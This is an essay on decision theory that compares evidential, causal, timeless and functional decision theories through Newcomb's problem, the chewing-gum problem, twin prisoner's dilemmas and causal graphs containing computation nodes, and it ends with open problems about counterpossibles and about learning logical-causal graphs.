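In *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano argues that for a follower of EDT, the statistical relationships that a causal diagram implies are all there is to causality, or at least all that matters for decisions. He describes his treatment as essentially the same as Yudkowsky's in the TDT paper, so the 2012 commenter may have had something like it in mind.

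Suppose an agent is choosing X in order to improve Y, and has a diagram whose independences match her beliefs. The diagram includes the agent herself and everything that goes into her decision. Let Z stand for all the inputs to X, and suppose she knows that Z = z. An intervention on X deletes one factor from the product, P(x | z). But with x and z both given, this factor is a fixed number, and it cancels when she works out probabilities conditional on them. So as long as the choice x has some chance of happening given those inputs:

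P(y | x, z) = P(y | do(x), z)

In that case EDT and CDT recommend the same act. The tickle defence of EDT relies on the same idea, and some numbers show how it works in the chewing-gum problem. As before, half of the population carries the gene. Suppose that 90% of carriers and 10% of other people have a craving for gum, that the gene influences chewing only through this craving, and that people nearly always do what the craving suggests. Among people who have the craving, 90% carry the gene, whether or not they chew. With Yudkowsky's death rates, the chance of a fatal abscess is:

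| | Chew | Do not chew |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9% | 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 11% = 90.2% |
| No craving | 0.1 × 89% + 0.9 × 8% = 16.1% | 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8% |

Chewing is better in both rows. EDT seemed to advise against it because the earlier calculation compared 80.9% with 19.8%, which amounts to comparing chewers who have the craving with abstainers who don't. That comparison is irrelevant to an agent who knows which row she is in.

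Ilya Shpitser objected in the comments that the post is confused, because causal and statistical graphs "are fundamentally not the same kind of object". His example was that A → B → C and A ← B ← C reflect the same statistical beliefs. This objection is correct, as the three graphs above show. He also objected that no practical decision theory puts the agent inside the graph as Christiano does. That seems wrong about the theories at issue here, since the standard graph of Newcomb's problem contains the agent's earlier state.

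Christiano couldn't tell whether the disagreement was about substance or only about terms. He answered that the two chains no longer reflect the same beliefs once the agent's decision is attached to them. The decision is correlated with C in decision → A → B → C, but it is independent of B and C in decision → A ← B ← C.

This is a good reply. Suppose some players in Newcomb's problem let a coin decide, and the predictor can't foresee how it will land. If acts influenced the contents of the box, the box would be full more often when the coin had landed on "one box". On the common-cause graph, it would be full equally often however the coin landed. So we could tell the two graphs apart from a record that included the coin, though not from a record of only acts and contents. But the coin is useful because it influences the act and has nothing else to do with the prediction. An ordinary decision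 in front of the boxes isn't like that, since the predictor has very probably foreseen it.

Another commenter saw a conflict in the post. Christiano says that an EDT agent cares only about statistical relationships, but he also says that she conditions on the inputs to her decision, and a joint distribution doesn't show which variables are inputs. The reply was that the inputs are things such as the agent's own observations and policy. Every decision theory needs inputs, so knowing them doesn't require a whole causal model.

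That seems fair for her observations, but much less convincing for the rest of Z. A further comment calls this step of the argument "wrong or at least badly incomplete" for someone who lacks introspective access to part of Z. She would be ignoring whatever she might learn about the world from the hidden inputs, without knowing what they are. If the woman deciding about gum can't notice her craving, the factor for her choice no longer cancels, and the misleading comparison returns.

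People who learn from other people's decisions often have this problem. One participant mentioned prediction markets in which traders bet on what will happen if the government adopts a policy. Traders might forecast high unemployment if a stimulus bill passes, because governments pass stimulus bills in recessions. Voters who took the forecast as a reason to oppose the bill would be making the mistake that CDT is meant to prevent, because the correlation comes from the inputs to the politicians' decisions, and the voters' decisions have different inputs.

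In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't know all the inputs to her act before she acts. If her graph has a computation node with an arrow to the act, the output of that computation is one of those inputs, and she learns it by deciding. EDT then takes one box and CDT takes both, even though they use the same graph and probabilities. They agree if "the decision" means the output of the computation, but that changes which variable the agent is setting.

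Christiano thinks the two theories can differ when an agent has an identical copy or somebody predicts her accurately enough. He says an EDT agent would then be inclined to treat logical facts about her decision as "causing" physical facts, while a CDT agent would ignore those correlations. He prefers the EDT agent's notion of causality because he thinks people developed the concept for making decisions. But someone could agree with him about the concept's origin and still think it concerns what an agent can change by intervening.

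### Acts that never happen

The equivalence equation also fails for any act the agent is certain not to perform. Conditional probabilities are normally ratios, and for such an act the ratio is zero divided by zero. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that CDT can still evaluate the act, but EDT can't. Without evaluating the act, an EDT agent has no basis for rejecting it.

The participant who answered suggested adding a little random noise to the agent's behaviour, calculating, and then letting the noise shrink to zero. They didn't expect this to cause serious problems unless the result depended on how one added the noise.

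In Newcomb's problem it does depend on that. Take an agent who is certain to take both boxes, and suppose first that her hand has a tiny chance of slipping, so that she takes only box B. The predictor can't foresee slips. If she does take one box, she must have slipped, and the predictor very probably expected her to take both. So the box has a 1% chance of being full:

- One box: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000
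- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Now suppose the tiny chance is that she had a one-boxing disposition all along, which the predictor would have detected. If she takes one box, it is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. Neither result changes as the chance shrinks. EDT recommends taking both boxes if the noise comes in after the prediction and one box if it comes in before. To choose between these recommendations, the agent has to specify where in the causal process the noise comes in, which a table of probabilities doesn't show.

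### A computer best left alone

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that conditioning on more variables can't always replace causal reasoning. In the paper's example, your computer works most of the time but occasionally freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should obviously leave it alone, because doing so won't change how likely it is to work, and anything you try will probably make it worse.

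Vassend builds a small model of such a system. A hidden part U has two possible states and influences a second part X, which usually matches it. Both parts influence whether the system works, which it does exactly when they match. If each state of U has a probability of 50% and X matches U 95% of the time, the system works 95% of the time when left alone. If you force X into either state, U no longer influences it, and the system works only 50% of the time.

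Conditioning only on the state of X gives the wrong answer. The system works 95% of the time when X happens to be in state 1, so forcing X into state 1 looks harmless. Averaging over U corrects the mistake. The system works in one of U's two equally likely states and fails in the other, so the probability that it works is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. This is called conditioning on a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlate, and here it gives the right figure for either kind of tampering.

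Vassend's objection is to how EDT represents leaving the system alone. He takes the claim that this makes no difference to mean that P(works | leave alone) = P(works). But P(works) is an average over everything you might do:

P(works) = P(leave alone) × P(works | leave alone) + P(tamper) × P(works | tamper)

If tampering makes things worse and has a nonzero probability, the average is below P(works | leave alone). An EDT agent then can't believe both that leaving the computer alone makes no difference and that tampering does harm. Vassend offers this as a proof that the two claims are contradictory. Strictly, they are compatible for an agent who is certain she won't tamper, because tampering then has no weight in the average.

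EDT still gets the right answer. If you think there is a 20% chance that you will tamper, the overall chance that the system works is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. Leaving it alone raises this to 95% and tampering lowers it to 50%, so you should leave it alone. Vassend accepts that EDT can reach the verdict this way, but he thinks the approach has a drawback. If the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, it seems natural to be two-thirds confident that it will work next week. An EDT agent can't use that number as her overall probability, because she must first account for what she might do.

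That doesn't seem much of a drawback. The record comes from weeks in which she left the computer alone, so she can use it to set the probability that the computer will work *if she leaves it alone* at two-thirds. If she might open it up with a screwdriver, she should be less confident overall that it will work.

The example becomes harder when we ask where the 50% comes from. An EDT agent who had seen hundreds of amateurs tamper with such systems could get it from their results. If she had seen only undisturbed systems, she would need to know that forcing X breaks its link with U and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Vassend considers a larger graph, with a variable for the agent's act and an arrow from it to X. Conditioning on the act in this graph gives the same probabilities as intervening on X. But someone has to supply those probabilities, and he argues that if EDT agents may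 use causal knowledge to do so, the distinction between EDT and CDT almost disappears. One could then "solve" the smoking case by setting P(cancer | smoke) equal to P(cancer | do(smoke)).

He goes too far in saying that EDT can't model the case. His stronger point is that the joint distribution of U, X and whether the system works doesn't determine what tampering would do. Conditioning on enough variables gives the causal answer when the agent knows which variables to condition on and what her act would change, but a Bayesian network doesn't supply either.

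### Variables that logic ties together

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who developed much of the modern theory of learning causal graphs from data, don't allow a causal graph to contain variables that are related to each other by logic or definition. The philosophers James Woodward and Daniel Hausman impose the same restriction.

A pavement's temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit illustrate the reason. They correlate perfectly, but neither causes the other. Suppose a graph treats them as two effects of the weather, and somebody intervenes to set the Celsius temperature to 20 degrees on a freezing day. Surgery leaves the Fahrenheit temperature at 32, which is 0 degrees Celsius, so the graph describes a pavement with two temperatures at once. To avoid this, Woodward tests whether it is possible to set each variable to any of its values while setting the others to any of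 theirs.

The relation between a computation node and a physical event need not break the rule. The product 678 × 987 is 669,186, but a calculator screen can show 669,168 if stray radiation hits a circuit. So the product and the display are distinct, and they can differ without logical contradiction.

But the node needs at least two possible values to be useful, and only one product is logically possible. With only that value, the node is a constant, which can't be correlated with anything or explain why two screens agree. Yudkowsky gives it a second value because the reasoner hasn't done the multiplication and can't rule that value out. This reasonably represents her uncertainty, but the graph then contains a state of affairs that logic excludes and no intervention could bring about.

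The violation is easier to see when a graph contains several logically related variables. Nodes for 678 × 987 and 678 × 988 can't vary separately, since the second product is always 678 larger. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a graph might have one node for the source code and another for its output. If a given program outputs "cooperate", nobody can change its output to "defect" without changing the program. The agent could leave the code out of the graph because she already knows it, but she would still be considering two outputs for a program that can have only one.

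Someone who wants computation nodes can reply that the rule exists to ensure that causal graphs represent physical interventions correctly, and that her graph has another purpose. That position is coherent, and she can keep the better forecasts that the node provides. But she can't then use the usual technical standard for causal graphs to show that a graph without the node is wrong. Pearl's definition of "Markovian" concerns whether the error terms in a model are independent, and satisfying it doesn't make a fact of arithmetic a cause.

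For a Bayesian network to be a causal model, MacDermott and colleagues write, it must also specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. They apply this to the agent's policy in the twin prisoner's dilemma, meaning the way of choosing that results when a computer compiles her source code. An intervention could change the physical result of compiling the code on her own machine, which would affect her act but not her twin's. Or it could change how that code compiles everywhere, which would affect both acts. Pearl's notion of intervention is the first, physical one, and they call a model that uses the second *logical-causal*. Both readings start from the same correlation between the twins, and the Markov condition doesn't determine which one an agent should use.

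## Whether the right graph turns causal decision theory into timeless decision theory

Even if everyone agreed to add a computation node to the graph of Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would still need to know which variable she sets when she chooses. The 2012 comment assumes that a correct graph turns CDT into TDT, but TDT changes both what the graph contains and where the agent intervenes, and one can make either change without the other.

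### One graph, two interventions

In the critics' preferred graph, arrows run from the computation to the act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. Suppose the act always matches the computation's output, and the predictor is 99% reliable for either output. Before deliberating, the agent thinks the two outputs are equally likely.

If she intervenes on the act, surgery removes the arrow from the computation to the act. The computation keeps its even odds, so the probability of a full box is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5:

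- One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

If she intervenes on the computation, the arrows out of it survive, and the act and the prediction change together:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She uses the same graph and the same probabilities both times. With the node added, CDT still recommends taking both boxes, by the same $1,000 margin as with the standard graph.

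The even odds don't matter. Suppose the agent is certain that her computation will output "one box", so she is 99% confident that the box is full. Intervening on the act now gives $990,000 for one box and $991,000 for both. Intervening on the computation still gives $990,000 and $11,000, because the output she is considering replaces whatever she believed about it. She can believe that the box is full and also think that it would probably be empty if her computation had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), TDT's successor, in this way against the objection that any one-boxer who is confident of a full box seems to have a reason to take the extra $1,000.

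Changing the node isn't enough by itself either. A commenter on *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon's LessWrong post, imagines a predictor who looks only at the colour of a dot on each player's forehead. Red dots have always marked people with a mental defect that makes them answer "one box" to any question, while blue dots have always marked people with working brains, all of whom have taken both boxes. The record of past games looks like Newcomb's, with rich one-boxers and poor two-boxers, but the output of a player's computation has no effect on her dot. The correct graph therefore has no arrow from the computation to the prediction, and the commenter thinks all the theories in Salamon's post would recommend taking both boxes.

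| | Agent sets her act | Agent sets her computation's output |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction depends on the computation | Both boxes | One box |
| Prediction depends only on the dot | Both boxes | Both boxes |

### How timeless decision theory chooses

Yudkowsky describes TDT's procedure informally in his 2010 paper. He postpones the formal version because he wants to add further steps, related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's requirement that a choice should still look best to someone who expects to make it. An earlier LessWrong post of his, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, gives a formula. With o for the possible outcomes, the agent chooses the output a that maximises:

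Σₒ U(o) × P(if this computation yielded a, o would follow | rest of the universe)

This is close to Gibbard and Harper's formula for CDT, with "this computation yielded a" in place of "I were to do a". Taken together, the post and the paper suggest these steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of the situation. Include a node for the output of the computation that the agent is now carrying out, with arrows to her act and to everything else that depends on that output.
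2. Condition on what she knows about the computation's starting state, including her beliefs and preferences.
3. For each possible output, cut the arrows into the output node and set its value.
4. Recalculate everything downstream of the output, even things she already knows, and leave the rest alone.
5. Work out the expected utility of each output and return the best one.

The surgery in step 3 prevents a mistake that the post describes. An agent is choosing among several options, including option 6, which is worth 6, and option 7, which is worth 7. She evaluates option 7 correctly. But when she supposes that she chooses option 6, she remembers that she always picks the most valuable option and infers that option 6 must be worth at least 7. Her inference is valid, but she already knows that option 6 is worth 6. Cutting the arrows into the output stops her from reasoning backwards from a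 supposed choice to the reasons that would have produced it. CDT's surgery on the act also prevents this, which is one reason to think of TDT as a relative of CDT.

In Newcomb's problem, the procedure gives the $990,000 and $11,000 above, so the agent takes one box. She also chews gum in the chewing-gum problem, though Yudkowsky first has to explain how the correlation between chewing and the gene could persist. If everyone followed CDT, they would all start chewing as soon as they read the second study, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. So he imagines a population in which people without the gene run a computation E, which outputs "avoid gum", and carriers run a different computation X. Louie, a carrier who doesn't know whether he has the gene, is deciding whether to chew.

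Louie's graph has an arrow from the gene to throat abscesses. The gene also determines whether E or X controls a person's chewing. But no arrow runs from the gene to the output of either computation, because a gene can affect which computation a brain carries out but not what the computation's answer is. Suppose that Louie thinks he has an even chance of being a carrier. Using the death rates from before, his chance of a fatal abscess is:

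- If X outputs "chew": 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%
- If X outputs "avoid": 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

The 11% is the same in both lines because people without the gene run E and avoid gum whatever X outputs. The probability of the gene doesn't change either, so Louie chews.

Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result for FDT in the smoking lesion version, where the agent values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion. Smoking is better by $1,000 times the probability that she has it. They also complain that the problem is contrived, because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. In his post, Yudkowsky goes further and says that an agent who can't observe her own preferences is already outside TDT as he formulated it. If she can observe them, she learns about the gene in step 2, before she considers any output, much as in the tickle defence.

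### Whether the new node is the one to set

Yudkowsky considers the objection that TDT assumes its favoured answer to Newcomb's problem by stipulating that when the agent changes one instance of a computation, the other instances change too. He replies with the example of the two calculators. He argues that an agent who knows her source code but not her decision needs a node for the decision in her causal graph, just as the graph of the calculators needed a node for the product. He says TDT follows from this.

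The calculator example gives a good reason to include a node for the product in the graph, but no reason to intervene on it. Someone who rewires the screen in Mongolia to show 669,168 shouldn't expect the screen on Neptune to change. To get TDT from the example, one must also assume that making a decision is like changing the product rather than like rewiring one of the screens, and two-boxers deny that.

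The 2010 paper also argues from what happens when agents test their predictions. Yudkowsky points out that a TDT agent who takes both boxes once, out of curiosity, will find the empty box she predicted. A CDT agent who is sure the box is empty, but takes only that box out of curiosity, will be surprised to find a million dollars. Yudkowsky also gives the CDT agent's reply that in a proper test, some outside force unknown to the predictor would press the button for one box. The box would then be empty, as CDT predicted. The two tests set different nodes in the causal graph, and each theory predicts correctly when the test sets the node that the theory itself sets.

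A related example is a stronger challenge to CDT. The predictor has filled box B in 63 of 100 past games, so a CDT agent uses 0.63 as her probability that it is full now. She can press a third button, which takes both boxes and also bets $100 that box B is full. If a winning bet pays $500, she calculates its expected value as 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But the predictor has almost certainly foreseen that she would take both boxes and left box B empty, so she will almost certainly lose the $100.

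Yudkowsky concludes that a CDT agent has to know her own decision in advance to choose wisely. That is a demanding requirement, but she may be able to meet it. If she works out that she will take both boxes, she lowers her probability that the box is full to 1%. The bet is then worth −$95, so she declines it, though she still takes both boxes afterwards. Models of deliberation like the one Fusco uses allow for this adjustment.

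### Act, innards or algorithm

*Decision theory* describes agents who set the act, agents who set their physical "innards", and agents who set their algorithm's output. Salamon draws a separate graph for each. A reader asked whether the agents needed different graphs or could start from the same one and operate in different places. Another commenter replied that the graphs differ, but the only *necessary* difference is the node on which the agent does surgery.

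The same exchange suggests how to combine the graphs, with an arrow from the algorithm to the agent's innards and one from her innards to her act. We can complete the picture by adding an arrow from her innards to the prediction, since the predictor scans her brain, and arrows from the algorithm to a twin's innards and from there to the twin's act. All three agents can now use this one graph:

| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
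|---|---|---|
| Her act | Both boxes | Defect |
| Her innards | One box | Defect |
| Her algorithm's output | One box | Cooperate |

An agent who sets her innards takes one box in Newcomb's problem because her innards affect the predictor's scan. They don't affect her twin's innards, so in the prisoner's dilemma she values her options as an agent who sets only her act would. If she thinks her twin is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth $500,000 to her and defecting $501,000. If she instead sets the output of the algorithm both twins run, their choices change together, and she compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting. In Salamon's own example, the opponent is unrelated to the agent but happens to run the same algorithm. An agent who sets her innards cooperates with this opponent only if having cooperative innards would physically cause the opponent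 to cooperate, for instance because the opponent can scan her.

Setting one's innards is an awkward compromise for someone who wants to remain a causal decision theorist. She relies only on physical arrows, so in that respect she has a better claim to the name than a TDT agent. But the scan examined her innards at 7 a.m., and at 8 a.m. she can't change how they were then. She can defend her calculation only if she thinks of herself as having chosen earlier, which was also the weak point in Spohn's argument.

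### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues make the choice of node explicit with *mechanised* causal graphs. In these graphs, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's *decision rule*, which specifies what she would do after each possible observation. In a problem with a single decision, this amounts to her policy. Their graph of Newcomb's problem has arrows from her decision rule to her decision and to the mechanism of the prediction, which affects the prediction. These arrows connect the decision and the prediction, as the earlier state does in the standard graph.

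An agent who intervenes on her decision cuts the link between it and her decision rule, and takes both boxes. If she intervenes on the rule instead, the prediction changes too, and she takes one box. This requires only physical causes, because the predictor has examined her.

Cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma does require something else, a logical intervention on the agent's rule. This changes how the code she shares with her twin compiles everywhere, so the graph has an arrow from her rule to her twin's. A physical intervention would leave her twin's rule as it was, and she would defect.

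MacDermott and colleagues use this distinction to define FDT as a version of CDT with a different node and a different kind of graph. Writing E[U | …] for expected utility:

CDT: E[U | do(act = a), observations], in a physical causal graph

FDT: E[U | do(decision rule = d)], in a logical-causal graph

There is also a difference in how the theories treat observations. CDT conditions on whatever the agent has seen. FDT does not, because a decision rule already covers every observation she might make. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateful* if it evaluates acts given the agent's observations, and *updateless* if it evaluates decision rules without conditioning on them. An agent can condition on her choice, intervene in a physical graph or intervene in a logical-causal graph, and she can do each of these in an updateful or an updateless way. That makes six theories:

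| Theory | How the agent evaluates an option | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act in a physical graph | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the act in a logical-causal graph | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
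| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule in a physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule in a logical-causal graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma, the agent observes nothing that bears on her choice, so updateless CDT differs from CDT only in which node it intervenes on. An agent who follows it gets the million dollars in Newcomb's problem but still defects in the twin dilemma. Salamon's agent who sets her innards reaches the same verdicts.

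Updateful FDT is more relevant to the 2012 comment because it keeps CDT's formula and changes only the graph. MacDermott and colleagues construct it by reversing the arrow between the decision rule and the decision. The agent's decision then logically affects her rule, and through it the prediction and her twin's rule. With this graph, do(act) gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so changing the graph changes what CDT's formula recommends, as the commenter claimed. As far as MacDermott and colleagues know, nobody had described this theory before, although they see some similarity to Spohn's.

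Such a theory gives the same three verdicts as EDT, but the two differ in the chewing-gum problem. Reversing the arrow between the rule and an agent's decision doesn't put the gene downstream of either, so intervening on the decision doesn't change the probability that she has the gene. An agent who follows updateful FDT can therefore chew, even if she has no craving to condition on.

### Two full boxes

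Updateful FDT and FDT recommend different choices in Transparent Newcomb, the version in which the agent can see into both boxes. As before, the predictor decides whether to fill box B based on what she expects the agent to do on seeing both boxes full. The agent looks and sees that both are full.

Updateful FDT conditions on that observation, as EDT and CDT do, so it also recommends taking both.

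FDT evaluates what to do *on seeing both boxes full* without assuming that she will see them full. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she found box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate, in effect:

- Leave the $1,000 on seeing both full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000
- Take both on seeing both full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000

An agent who finds box B empty has no reason to leave the $1,000, so q should be 1. The two options are then worth $990,010 and $11,000, and she leaves the $1,000 when both boxes are full. She has no doubt that the million dollars is in front of her. But when she considers taking both boxes, she imagines her decision function giving that output for "both full", in which case the predictor would probably have left box B empty and she would be looking at an empty box instead.

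Suppose the predictor tried to foresee which boxes the agent would take. The agent could then adopt the rule of taking one box if box B is empty and both if it is full, and every prediction would be false. MacDermott and colleagues show that a graph of this version of the problem contains a loop, because the decision affects the prediction, the prediction affects what the agent sees, and what she sees affects her decision. They avoid the loop by letting predictions depend on the decision rule instead of the decision.

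Their recipe for updateful FDT seems to bring the loop back. Reversing the arrow between rule and decision creates a path from the decision to the rule, to the prediction, to what the agent sees, and back to the decision. Surgery on the decision breaks the loop, so the agent can still calculate that she should take both boxes. But a causal graph is supposed to be acyclic before any intervention. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the act influences the prediction in the correct graph of Newcomb's problem, because that arrow creates a cycle once the boxes are transparent.

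### Where timeless decision theory fits

TDT belongs with the functional theories in this classification because the agent intervenes on a logical variable. It is less clear whether TDT is updateful. In step 2, the agent conditions on the starting state of her computation, and the formula takes the rest of the universe as given, which sounds updateful. But in step 4, she recalculates anything downstream of her output, including things she has already observed.

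Yudkowsky's post illustrates the exception with a version of the traveller in the desert in which the driver wants $100. Once the traveller has reached the city, she knows that the driver rescued her. An agent who treated the rescue as fixed would keep her money. The TDT agent reasons that if she had decided not to pay, the driver would have left her in the desert, so she pays.

Transparent Newcomb has the same structure, with the full box in place of the rescue. The box's contents are downstream of the computation's output, so a TDT agent recalculates them and leaves the $1,000 behind. TDT therefore gives FDT's answers in all three columns of the table. If the agent instead held fixed everything she had seen, she would take both boxes, and her theory would be hard to distinguish from updateful FDT.

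TDT and FDT can disagree when the agent observes something that her output does not influence. In the *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails.

The agent's output has no effect on the coin, so in TDT's calculation it stays tails. Paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing, and she refuses. FDT doesn't condition on the coin. For an agent who follows FDT, a rule of paying on tails is worth

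0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and a rule of refusing is worth nothing, so she pays.

| | Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Counterfactual mugging, coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful FDT | Take both boxes | Refuse |
| TDT | Take one box | Refuse |
| FDT | Take one box | Pay |

So TDT lies between the two functional rows of MacDermott and colleagues' table, at least as Yudkowsky describes it in his post. He contrasts TDT with the updateless theory that Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov were developing, which he calls "even stranger" because it ignores every fact except which inputs the computation has received.

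### When the two theories coincide

The 2012 comment is right if "CDT" covers any theory that tells an agent to set her decision variable, trace what depends on it and add up the utilities. TDT is then CDT with the computation's output as the decision variable and with dependence on computations counted as causal. The formulas have the same form, and TDT shares the feature that makes CDT attractive in the chewing-gum problem, which is that the agent's choice can't change anything upstream of it.

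The drawback of this reading is that "CDT" no longer refers to a single position on Newcomb's problem. It covers both the agent who sets her innards and the agent who sets her act, and the two disagree. Gibbard, Harper and Lewis defended something more specific, because the variable in their formulas is what the agent does now.

If CDT means setting the physical act, adding a computation node doesn't change its verdict, because two-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, $501,000 against $500,000. An orthodox two-boxer can therefore accept such nodes and still take both boxes. She would change her mind only if the graph also put the prediction downstream of her act. Her theory would then be updateful FDT, which agrees with TDT about the ordinary Newcomb problem and the twins but disagrees about the transparent boxes.

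The two theories also agree in ordinary life, where nobody has copied the agent or predicted her. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and FDT all assign the same expected utilities when everything that correlates with the agent's act does so because the act causes it. A student deciding whether to revise, for example, gets the same answer whichever node she takes herself to be setting.

Gary Drescher, whose proposal for a decision theory prompted Yudkowsky's post, described TDT without mentioning a different node. The agent can ask what would be true if she performed a certain physical act, in a suitable sense of "if". When she supposes her act, she also supposes that the same computation gives the corresponding output wherever it runs, and she follows the causal consequences from all of those places. Drescher thought this was the same theory in other words, with the advantage that people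 could compare TDT and CDT as rival accounts of what would happen if they acted.

This shows that the difference could equally be about what to hold fixed when supposing an act, rather than about nodes. Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper, framed it that way before anyone used graphs. But Drescher's version doesn't remove the difference, because in CDT's sense of "if", the agent's copy would still do whatever it was going to do.

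Rewriting herself would not turn a CDT agent into a TDT agent either. Drescher had proposed that agents should decide which facts to take into account by asking which choice would lead to the best results. Yudkowsky replied that the answer depends on the theory they start with. If a CDT agent asks this at 7 a.m., she will decide to use TDT wherever her program has a physical effect after 7, because a predictor who examines her later will see the new program and fill the box. She will keep using CDT for correlations that arose earlier, since changing her program now can't affect a prediction made at 6. She will still be content with this mixture when she reconsiders it. If the 6 a.m. predictor then offers her two boxes, she will take both, no matter how many computations her graph contains.

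## Whether a graph containing computations can be defined and learned

Anyone who calls CDT's graph incorrect must have some idea of a correct one. The proposed correction, a logical-causal graph, is easy to draw for textbook problems because the problem description specifies who is a twin and who is a predictor. In a real situation, an agent would have to find the arrows herself, and she would need a standard for judging which arrows are correct.

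In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky requires a graph's error terms to be independent. This isn't enough to identify a single graph, because several graphs can meet that condition, as they do for the record of past Newcomb games.

### What an experiment can test

An experimenter can check a physical causal graph by assigning acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues describe a similar experiment for a theory that evaluates decision rules, with rules assigned instead of acts. In Newcomb's problem, the experimenter would give each subject a rule before the predictor examines them. Box B would be full for 99% of subjects with a one-boxing rule and 1% of the others, which supports an arrow from the rule to the prediction. But if she changed the rule on one twin's machine in the prisoner's dilemma, the other twin would behave as before.

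To imitate a logical intervention, she could install the same randomly chosen program on both machines. But this experiment can't test whether the machines run one computation, because she would be changing both only because she had already decided that they do. She would also be replacing one program with another, whereas an FDT agent wants to know what would happen if its *own* program gave a different output. No experiment can arrange that, because what a program returns for a given input is a mathematical fact.

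MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem". They accept that people can often imagine how the world would look if all instances of some source code behaved differently, but they wrote in 2023 that they couldn't yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover the effects of such a change from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call the same gap "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. Their formula takes the graph as an input, as CDT's does, but Pearl had explained how to infer causal structure from data, and nobody had done the same for the other kinds of dependence that FDT needs.

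CDT's causal graphs also require someone to decide what counts as the agent's act. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that a detailed description of a machine contains transistors but no single node for "the agent's act". Drawing a boundary around the act can leave out relevant facts, such as that some choices take more computation and could overheat the machine. A logical-causal graph requires the same simplification, and its author must also separate algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out. Both graphs rely on judgement, but experiments can show that a physical arrow is wrong.

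MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that an agent could avoid the problem by conditioning on her decision rule instead of intervening on it, which requires only observations of similar agents. They think this is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only in cases like the smoking lesion, which philosophers suspect of being badly defined. But an agent who does this can't justify one-boxing by appealing to a better causal graph, because her reasoning doesn't use one.

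### Supposing that a program returns something else

If an agent's program returns "one box" when given a description of Newcomb's problem, no other output is logically possible. To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent still has to ask what would happen if the same program returned "both boxes" for the same input. Philosophers call a supposition that contradicts logic or mathematics a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

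Ideally, they would have an operator, true(φ), that revises an agent's probabilities to represent a world where the sentence φ is true, whether or not it actually is. The agent could use it to work out how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if only finitely many pairs of primes differed by two, and to choose the act a with the highest expected utility given true(my program returns a). They don't know how to define this operator, so they assume the graph is already given.

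Formal proof is an obvious candidate. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that considers possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the outcome follows if the agent's program selects a particular policy. It returns the first policy for which it finds such a proof. Nobody has to draw a graph or find copies of the agent, because the proof has to account for any copies that affect the outcome.

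The procedure can fail because, in classical logic, a false statement implies everything. For example, if a trivial program always returns "Low" when the options are "High", "Med" and "Low", worth 3, 2 and 1, we can prove that it never returns "Med". We can therefore prove that if it returns "Med", the outcome is 3, so the procedure might recommend "Med" as the program's best option.

An agent that uses the procedure to make its own choices avoids this mistake. If it found a proof that it wouldn't select some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, and would select it. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so if the axioms are sound, no such proof exists. But the procedure needs a proof of a definite outcome, so it has trouble with outcomes that depend on chance. It also needs unlimited power to find out which proofs exist, and it doesn't explain what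 would have happened if the trivial program had returned "Med".

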